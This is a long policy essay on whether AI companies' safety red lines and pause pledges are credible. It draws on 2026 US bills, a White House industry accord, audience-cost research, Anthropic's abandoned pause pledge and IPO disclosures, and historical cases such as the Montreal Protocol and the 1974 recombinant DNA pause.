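Several bills in the US Congress would give the federal government direct power over dangerous models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, a cabinet secretary could restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts. Violations would cost up to $10 million each per day, and wilful ones would be crimes. The bill's text (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will foreseeably contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

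The daily fine would quickly exceed any fine in state law. But the company with $20 billion in revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if one model earned a fifth of that, the fine for a single violation would do little more than cancel the model's income. The threat of prosecution may be a stronger deterrent. The bill would create an enforcer with real power, but the secretary must first decide in each case that the danger is imminent, so a developer would still have to guess whether the secretary would act.

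Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a narrower bill from the same week, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu. It would require companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The bill resembles prompt corrective action in that companies would have to prepare the means of enforcement before anyone needed it.

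The Secure A.I. Development Act, proposed by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a new model at least 21 days before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available. That is a small sum for a large developer, but the minimum would rule out a fine of zero, the option the European Commission used in 2016.

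None of these bills had become law by the autumn. Senators from both parties were negotiating a broader bill. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that a bipartisan bill would appear before the November elections.

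On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. That procedure skips the usual debate but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner promised to keep trying but did not expect Congress to return until after the elections on 3 November. The bill can still pass by an ordinary vote. But a precommitted consequence takes as much effort to enact as any other law, and opponents can keep it from taking effect just by delaying it.

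State officials can go to court without waiting for Congress. Florida's attorney general, for example, has asked a court to act against OpenAI. A court order is more dependable than a promise because disobeying it can bring penalties for contempt. But the order comes only after an official chooses to sue and a judge agrees, so a developer cannot know in advance which conduct will lead to one.

### The White House accord

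On 29 September 2026, while the Senate was stuck, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at a White House meeting on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the commitment's four layers of checks.

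First, internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

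The accord's layers of review are a good way to find problems. Banks use similar layers, and the outside evaluator could catch what the internal team misses or prefers not to report. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the company chooses its evaluator, as it does under the arrangements that METR works with. The accord is hardly a red line, because it sets no threshold at which a company must stop and no penalty for one that skips an audit or ignores the result.

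Trump called the voluntary AI accord "morally binding". He expected the companies to police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but the accord commits them only to regular meetings about safety standards. It gives them no right to inspect one another, which they would need to find failures to report.

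Trump also said that he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Within days he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Senior officials could put considerable informal pressure on a company. But on the day of the signing Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, so a company that broke the accord had little reason to expect punishment from him.

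Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the measures the companies promised were existing practice or earlier commitments. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. That shows a company will sometimes make a real sacrifice without any outside penalty, but OpenAI made the decision itself, and no rule required it to do the same next time.

The best argument for the accord is that it could become law. Its text says that codifying the four layers in laws or regulations may make sense over time. California set a precedent when it made safety frameworks compulsory after several developers had published them voluntarily. Legislators can more easily require what the leading companies already do, and those companies would find it awkward to call their own promise unworkable.

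The accord could equally reduce the pressure for a law. A politician who opposes regulation can now point to a signed commitment and ask for time to see whether it works. Two weeks earlier, in a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition had argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. The signatories wanted mandatory independent audits and government standards, and asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

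Part of the accord could become enforceable without a new law. SB 53 already requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors and how its internal governance ensures that it follows its own rules. If a company writes the accord's audits into that framework and then skips one, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission could also act, since it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception of customers, and a broken promise about audits is similar. Either way, officials must choose to bring a case, and in California the company can first rewrite the promise.

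## Audience costs: who makes a broken promise expensive

An audience cost is the penalty that voters, staff, customers, investors or others impose on a leader or company for going back on a public commitment. It may deter them from abandoning a red line even if no court or automatic penalty stands behind it. A president who has threatened to punish anyone who crosses the line may follow through because voters would despise a bluff. A company that has promised to stay behind its own line may keep its word because its engineers would otherwise leave. In both cases, the audience has to notice the broken promise, care about it, and be able to do something about it.

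### Why a rival might believe a public threat

A government knows how much it cares about a dispute, but its rival has to guess. Since the more determined side tends to win concessions, every government has a reason to exaggerate its determination. A private assurance that it will fight is therefore weak evidence, because a government that was bluffing would give the same assurance.

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that public threats are more credible if voters punish leaders who back down from them. Some leaders who don't intend to fight will then avoid making threats, so a rival can infer that a leader who threatens in public is more likely to mean it. Making the threat also gives the leader a stronger reason not to back down later.

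Fearon modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any time, and backing down does a leader more political damage the longer the confrontation lasts. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. He concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than dictatorships.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) called this method "tying hands" and distinguished it from "sinking costs," or spending up front. Suppose an enforcer would lose 60 by punishing a crossing and 40 by backing down. It would back down. If it first made a public threat, and would lose another 30 with voters by abandoning it, then backing down would lose it 70, so it would punish. If it instead spent 30 on sending warships, that money would be gone whatever it did next. It would still lose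 60 more by punishing and only 40 more by backing down, so it would back down.

The warships can persuade the target only by showing how much the enforcer cares, so they must cost more than a bluffer would spend. An enforcer that stands to lose 40 would spend 30 on a bluff that worked. A public threat, by contrast, carries no penalty for the leader if it succeeds. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands with public threats, but they also run a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made retreat painful may have to fight if the rival doesn't yield.

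### What survey experiments found

In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz tested whether voters punish empty threats. He gave more than 1,100 American adults a story in which one country invades another. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to send troops and then did not send them. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and higher still if the president had escalated before backing down.

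In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 2,226 Americans recruited online and added versions in which the president broke a promise to stay out. They randomly assigned participants to one of six versions and asked whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation.

| What the president did | Approved |
|---|---|
| Said the country would stay out, and stayed out | 51% |
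| Threatened to send troops, and sent them | 53% |
| Threatened to send troops, then did not | 29% |
| Threatened to send troops, then did not, citing new information | 65% |
| Said the country would stay out, then sent troops | 41% |
| Said the country would stay out, then sent troops, citing new information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for making an empty threat, compared with staying out from the start, and 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out, compared with carrying out a threat. The broken promise is the closer parallel to an AI company that promises to hold back and then goes ahead. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have heard an unspoken "at this time" in the promise to stay out, which made the reversal look less blatant.

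Trager and Vavreck (2011) had pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz compared backing down only with staying out, whereas a leader who has already made a threat must choose between backing down and fighting. In the table, fighting is 24 points more popular than backing down. But Levy and colleagues didn't tell respondents how many soldiers died or whether the intervention succeeded, so a real war could easily be less popular.

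The fourth row is the hardest for the theory to explain. The president with the highest approval made a threat, then abandoned it, explaining that new intelligence and military experts had shown that intervention was not in the country's interest. Similarly, in a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, 39% approved of a president who backed down with such an excuse and 33% approved of one who never made a threat, though the difference could have been chance. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately, and each reduced disapproval of the president for backing down.

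If a plausible excuse removes the audience cost, the commitment binds only leaders who can't find one. AI companies will usually have an excuse, because their field changes every month and they hold most of the evidence about their own models. An audience that could check that evidence would be harder to satisfy.

In 2016 Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed that part of the disapproval in Tomz's experiment came from people who disliked the threat itself, whatever the president did afterwards. More hawkish respondents cared more about the inconsistency. A leader's audience cost therefore depends on who the audience is and what it wanted. In 2023 *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated a version of Tomz's experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. People punished empty threats in all seven countries, though the average effect was about half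 the size of the original.

All these experiments measure how people react to a short invented story moments after reading it. They show that many people dislike broken threats. Historians would have to determine whether that dislike is strong enough to change what a government does.

### Few leaders seem to have paid

In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They offer several reasons. Leaders think it imprudent to make threats that clearly commit them, so they keep their words vague. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. When voters do care about national honour, they care even if the leader made no explicit threat. And dictators who receive threats often don't understand democratic politics as the theory requires. A year later the historian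 Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence that audience costs had decided any of them.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who would be punished heavily for backing down avoid that position, so we should rarely see the punishment happen. The same selection problem hides a red line's successes. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory somewhat less useful, because if leaders respond to the danger of audience costs by making their threats vague, few public threats commit leaders to following through.

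Scholars also disagree about how foreign audiences react when a state backs down once. Schelling and many policymakers since have assumed that they will be less likely to believe its next threat. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argued that this assumption mostly gets psychology wrong, because people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by the other side's character and behaviour they like by its circumstances. A rival that wanted you to back down will therefore conclude that circumstances forced you to, and will not count on your doing it again.

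Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), a study of how officials assessed their enemies in crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War. The officials looked mainly at the balance of power and the interests at stake. Between 1958 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials took his later threats no less seriously.

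In 2015 Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged this with statistics on disputes between states, which showed that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They argue that Press and Mercer looked in the wrong place, because challengers consider a defender's record before they start a crisis, while officials' discussions during the crisis focus on what is new. Their evidence is correlational, and states that back down may be weaker in ways the data don't measure. But it fits the reasoning about selection better than the case studies do, and it suggests that the damage from a broken red line will show up as more frequent tests of other lines.

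### Syria, 2012 to 2018

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked Obama what might lead him to use force in Syria's civil war. He answered that his calculation would change if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" began moving around or being used. The phrase did not clearly cover small attacks. By June 2013 American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. Obama responded with more military support for the rebels.

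On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other estimates were much lower. Obama prepared to strike. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against joining him, and two days later he announced that he would first ask Congress, where he did not have the votes. In a Pew Research Center survey in early September, 63% of Americans opposed air strikes.

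On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry said that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad wouldn't do it. Russia took up the idea the same day. By 14 September the United States and Russia had an agreement, and Congress never voted on a strike. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of these left the country in June 2014. An American ship neutralised the 600 most dangerous tonnes at sea, and commercial plants finished destroying the rest in January 2016.

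The attacks continued. From 2014, Syrian helicopters dropped barrels of chlorine on rebel-held towns. Syria was allowed to keep chlorine because it has many ordinary uses, but the convention forbids using it as a weapon. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people, which suggested that Syria had kept or remade some of what it claimed to have surrendered. President Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the airbase the planes had flown from. A year later, after an attack on Douma killed more than 40 people, the United States, Britain and France hit three sites with about 100 missiles. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research organisation in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks during the war up to early 2019, about 90% of them after the summer of 2013.

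The argument that the line collapsed is the simpler one, because Assad escaped punishment in 2013 and kept using gas for years. Some critics add that the episode encouraged Russia to seize Crimea six months later, but nobody has shown this, and Russia had strong reasons of its own once Ukraine's government fell.

Obama later said he was proud of the decision. Air strikes could not have safely destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, much of it in places that nobody outside Syria could find. The threat of a strike led to the removal of most of the arsenal without an attack, and kept it away from the jihadist groups that overran much of the country in 2014. On this reading the threat worked, because Assad and his Russian patron took it seriously enough to make a large concession to avert it, even when Congress looked likely to refuse to authorise a strike.

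The two readings mostly concern different demands. In Schelling's terms, deterrence failed and compellence worked, though incompletely. The strikes of 2017 and 2018 don't show whether punishment would have worked better in 2013. Chlorine attacks continued after the first strike. They became rare after the second, but by then the government had retaken most of the towns where it had used gas.

American voters did not behave as audience-cost theory predicts. In another Pew survey, taken just after the deal, 67% approved of Obama's decision to hold off and try diplomacy. They had never wanted the strike, and his inconsistency bothered them less than a new war would have. The reversal hurt his standing with foreign-policy experts, opposition politicians and allies such as France, which had been ready to join the attack, but none of them could remove him from office.

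### Who can punish an AI company

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that some dictators' threats are as believable as those of elected leaders because a ruler can face audience costs without voters. He faces them if a group such as the party elite has the motive and the means to act together against him, and foreigners can see this. An AI company's audiences differ greatly in their motive, their ability to act together, and how visible both are to outsiders.

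A company's staff are the audience best placed to punish it for breaking a promise. Skilled researchers are scarce, they can see much of what happens inside the company, and they already talk to one another. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But they used their power to defeat the directors who were supposed to oversee him. Many were also about to sell shares whose value depended on the company's growth. Employees who hold shares lose money if their employer pauses, which gives them a reason to tolerate a broken promise.

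Customers can take their business elsewhere, but few choose a model for its maker's policy on catastrophic risk, and a buyer who leaves over a broken promise may find that rivals never made one. Investors can sell their shares or refuse to buy them, but at Anthropic they can do little else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale documents as letting its founders run it more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. Regulators can treat a broken promise as deception or as a breach of a published safety framework. Campaigners can't punish a company themselves, so they need to persuade one of the other audiences to do it.

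A public accusation may have little effect on a company, as Google's experience in 2025 shows. In March it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, and published a short one some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them, and it suffered no visible loss of customers or investment.

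An audience can punish a broken promise only if it knows about it, and several groups of researchers have tried to track whether AI companies keep theirs. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) graded 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023, using only what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting their models' files from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it told nobody what it did. Because outsiders can't tell which, a company has little reason to spend money on keeping a promise when nobody can see whether it was kept.

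The Seoul commitments included a promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By Williams and Freund's count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by early 2026. Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. These companies had kept their promise to publish a framework, but almost none had specified a level of ability at which it would pause development, which is the part that an audience could hold against them.

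Both sets of scores depend on which criteria the graders chose, and a company can score well by disclosing a lot. But they give journalists and legislators something more definite to quote than a general suspicion of broken promises.

### Costly signals from AI companies

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs to AI and added two other kinds of signal. Installment costs are those a company commits to keep paying, such as regular outside audits. Reducible costs are paid at the start but shrink if the company behaves as it said it would. For example, an expensive effort to make a model easier to interpret may later save money on testing.

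One of their cases was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up a race. Imbrie and colleagues considered this a costly signal, since the company gave up a chance to be first. But the public could hardly see it, because an unreleased product gets no news coverage. They contrasted it with OpenAI's long report on the dangers of GPT-4, which was widely read but overshadowed by the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman's complaint to her about the paper was part of the quarrel that led to his dismissal.

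A sunk cost like Anthropic's delay is some evidence of what a company valued at the time, but it leaves the company free to act differently next year. Only a commitment that ties its hands constrains its later choices, which is why the pause pledge in Anthropic's scaling policy mattered so much to the people who relied on it.

### The price of dropping a pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge, citing what its competitors were doing. The immediate consequence was criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that almost all mainstream coverage described the change as a retreat from the company's core safety promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to his mast. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable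 and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also wanted the company held to account for the promise.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers the new policy an improvement, wrote that he felt "something like mourning or grief" for the original one. He said that he and colleagues had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they proved to be, and that the original policy had helped recruit people worried about safety. Anthropic thus had the benefits of a binding promise for more than two years before it faced any consequences for breaking it.

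The reaction also softened as people considered the company's explanation, much as the experiments on new information would predict. Williams and Freund say they were rather negative at first but became more positive when they looked at the details, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still think the pledge increased the consequences of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, which would once have attracted heavy scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They doubt the company would face the same response if it published a report that called the risk unacceptable but justified the release.

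The company's critics also came to doubt its later promises. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that when that reassurance lapsed, the scaling policy took its place. Mowshowitz now wants readers to read "committed" in the company's statements as "intending". This looks like the kind of reputation that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe. But these critics did not want the company to back down, so Mercer's theory would also predict that they would blame its character.

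Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw the anger as another reason to avoid hard commitments. Mowshowitz answered that the anger was the enforcement mechanism. Both have a point. If people punish a company for breaking a firm promise and ignore companies that never made one, the safest course is to promise nothing, and Anthropic now describes many of its safety goals as non-binding. The presidents Snyder and Borghard studied kept their threats vague for the same reason.

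Customers showed no sign of minding. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's share-sale filing, gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, $11.6 billion of it in the second quarter. Revenue therefore more than doubled from the first quarter, when Anthropic dropped the pledge and took in about $4.7 billion. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Nobody can say what sales would have been had the company kept its word, because its models had improved, demand for AI was soaring across the industry, and a dispute with the US Department of War had earned it admirers in the same months. A small loss of customers would not show up in these figures, but a large one is hard to reconcile with them.

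Departures are harder to interpret. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards self-improving systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that earlier resignations from AI companies had included similar warnings, but that this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the message. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions the abandoned pledge. But Coxon left more than six months after the pledge was abandoned, and he objected to the whole industry's race, so the abandonment can't be shown to have caused his departure.

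Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down (Daily Sabah, *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future*, 2026). He may have been responding to his staff, but he may equally have planned to say it anyway. If staff pressure did prompt the speech, it led to no new limit on the company.

### Announcing a crossing to investors

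The share sale in November was a sharper test because Anthropic told investors it had reached one of its own danger thresholds while asking them for money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. By 10 November, Anthropic had amended the filing to state that it "has met" its threshold for accelerated AI research, replacing the earlier wording "may imminently meet", according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

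Two days after that, The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) reported orders for about six times the shares on offer. By 16 November, orders had reached nearly seven times the supply, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (2026). CNA's *Hot demand lifts Anthropic IPO price to US$83 a share* (2026) reported that demand then pushed the price to $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from a target of $1.4 trillion the week before.

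These figures overstate investors' enthusiasm. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, cautions that such orders are non-binding and padded. Investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they request tend to ask for more than they want. There was also no parallel sale without the announcement, so we can't tell whether some buyers stayed away or offered less because of it. The figures do rule out an investor revolt large enough to threaten the sale.

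An audience that profits when a red line is crossed will not enforce it, however closely it watches. Anthropic's investors had a reason to welcome the news that a threshold had been crossed. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Shareholders could therefore take the crossing as a sign that the plan was working, even though it meant to safety researchers that a danger had come closer.

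Campaigners tried to change investors' minds on 18 November, the day before trading began. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised an open letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the mathematician Peter Scholze, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and technologists such as Guillaume Verdon, better known for wanting AI to develop faster. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, urged people to consider whether the returns were worth risking their loved ones' lives. The sale went ahead the next morning at the higher price.

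The letter arrived too late to affect most orders, so it was a weak test of what campaigners can do. It also singled out the company that had published the most about its thresholds. If a campaign punishes companies more for disclosing their thresholds than for saying nothing, other companies will learn to say nothing.

Investors do have one strong form of leverage over a company that sells shares in the United States: under the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue it over a material falsehood or omission in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. On 5 November METR published its finding about the speed of Anthropic's research, and leaving the filing's old wording in place after that would have been risky. This may help explain why the filing became so plain so quickly, though the company has given its own reasons. The law obliges a company to tell shareholders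 that it has crossed its line, but not to stop.

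## Reciprocity: keeping a line when rivals do not

AI companies that decline to stop usually argue that if they hold back and a competitor does not, they will lose their customers and the dangerous model will be built anyway. A simple game-theory example shows when this argument is sound and what kind of promise could address it.

### Two companies and a dangerous model

Companies X and Y must each decide whether to build a more dangerous kind of model. They compete for a market worth 60, which they split if they make the same choice. If only one builds the model, it takes the whole market. A catastrophe would cost each company 200. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if neither builds the model, 20% if one does and 25% if both do, so each company's expected loss from a catastrophe is 0, 40 or 50.

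| | Y stops | Y goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **X stops** | X gets 30, Y gets 30 | X gets −40, Y gets 20 |
| **X goes on** | X gets 20, Y gets −40 | X gets −20, Y gets −20 |

Each company does best if both stop. But if X expects Y to continue, X loses 40 by stopping and 20 by continuing. If X stopped alone, it would give up its half of the market and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by only five percentage points.

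Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each company wants to do whatever the other does. If p is the chance that Y stops, X can expect 70p − 40 from stopping and 40p − 20 from going on, so it should stop only if p is above two-thirds. More rivals make stopping harder to justify. If X has five rivals, any of which could take the market, and thinks each is 90% likely to stop, the chance that all five do is 59%, which is below two-thirds, so X goes on.

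If a company that goes on alone wins 80 instead of 60, perhaps because its lead opens new markets, it gets 80 − 40 = 40, which is more than the 30 it would get if both stopped. X now wants to go on even if it is certain Y will stop, and Y reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies go on and lose 20, when each could have had 30.

AI companies face different strategic problems depending on what they think the winner of the race would get. An executive who expects the first company with self-improving AI to dominate the economy faces a prisoner's dilemma. If the executive instead expects that company to lose control of its system, the problem is a stag hunt, and the executive mainly needs to know what the other companies will do.

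### How a conditional promise helps, and how it becomes an excuse

In a stag hunt, each company need only promise to stop if the other does, provided each can check that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each must also expect that if it cheats, its rival will resume. If company X continues in secret and company Y finds out halfway through and follows, X gets 40 for half the period and −20 for the other half. That averages 10, which is less than X would have got by stopping. The sooner Y notices, the less X gains from cheating, so reciprocity works poorly without verification.

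The wording of the promise also matters. A company can say "we will stop unless you continue" or "we will stop once you have stopped". If both companies make the first promise, both stop, but if both make the second, each waits for the other and they can race indefinitely without either breaking its word.

Even a promise to stop unless a rival continues can become an excuse if the company that made it also decides whether a rival has continued. The company will usually have some evidence that one has, and the more rivals it has, the easier such evidence is to find. A useful conditional promise therefore needs to take effect without waiting for anyone else to move first, and someone other than the company needs to judge whether a rival has continued.

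### The Montreal Protocol

Governments solved a similar problem in 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A country that cut production alone risked losing the business to foreign factories.

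The negotiators dealt with the fear of moving first by agreeing that the treaty would bind nobody until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify early without the risk of cutting consumption alone. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer places to sell. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these limits turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each country wanted to join once enough others had. China and India held out until members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. Every member of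 the United Nations has since joined.

The ozone problem was easier than the AI problem in some important ways. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted, as Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The largest American producer, DuPont, also expected to sell the substitutes. And anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

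An AI agreement could still copy both devices. It could take effect only once developers controlling, say, nine-tenths of the computing power for frontier training had accepted it. Governments could then deny chips, cloud services or customers to developers that stayed out. Companies would have trouble arranging this alone, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

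### The recombinant DNA pause

Molecular biologists managed a shorter pause without a treaty. By 1973 they had learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, one of which joined animal virus genes to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the leading method, so several of the scientists best placed to do these experiments were the first to give them up.

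No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its federal grants.

The pause lasted about seven months, and few laboratories had the skills to break it. Their scientists knew each other and depended on the same journals and funders. They competed for discoveries but had no products to sell. Boyer didn't co-found Genentech, the first big company based on the technique, until 1976.

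Competition soon strained the rules that followed. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified version. In 2008 Berg wrote that Asilomar would be harder to repeat because so many scientists now worked for companies. AI developers are as few as the laboratories of 1974, but the leading ones have billions of dollars in revenue at stake.

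### Anthropic's pledge and its escape clause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first scaling policy, built on if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified level of ability, the company would put specified safeguards in place. If its models' abilities grew faster than it could prepare those safeguards, it would pause training or delay release. With one narrow exception, it promised to do this whatever its rivals did.

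Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. In the first version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and make a case for regulation to the US government.

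The first exception might never have applied, but the second was likely to apply eventually, since Anthropic had several strong rivals and would itself judge whether their safeguards were equivalent. Still, the default was to stop, and the company would have had to explain publicly why it was continuing.

Anthropic never used the escape clause. In May 2025, it had its next level of safeguards ready when it decided that a new model might need them, so the pledge did not force it to pause. It removed the pledge in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives rivals as the main reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought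 it likely enough to prepare for.

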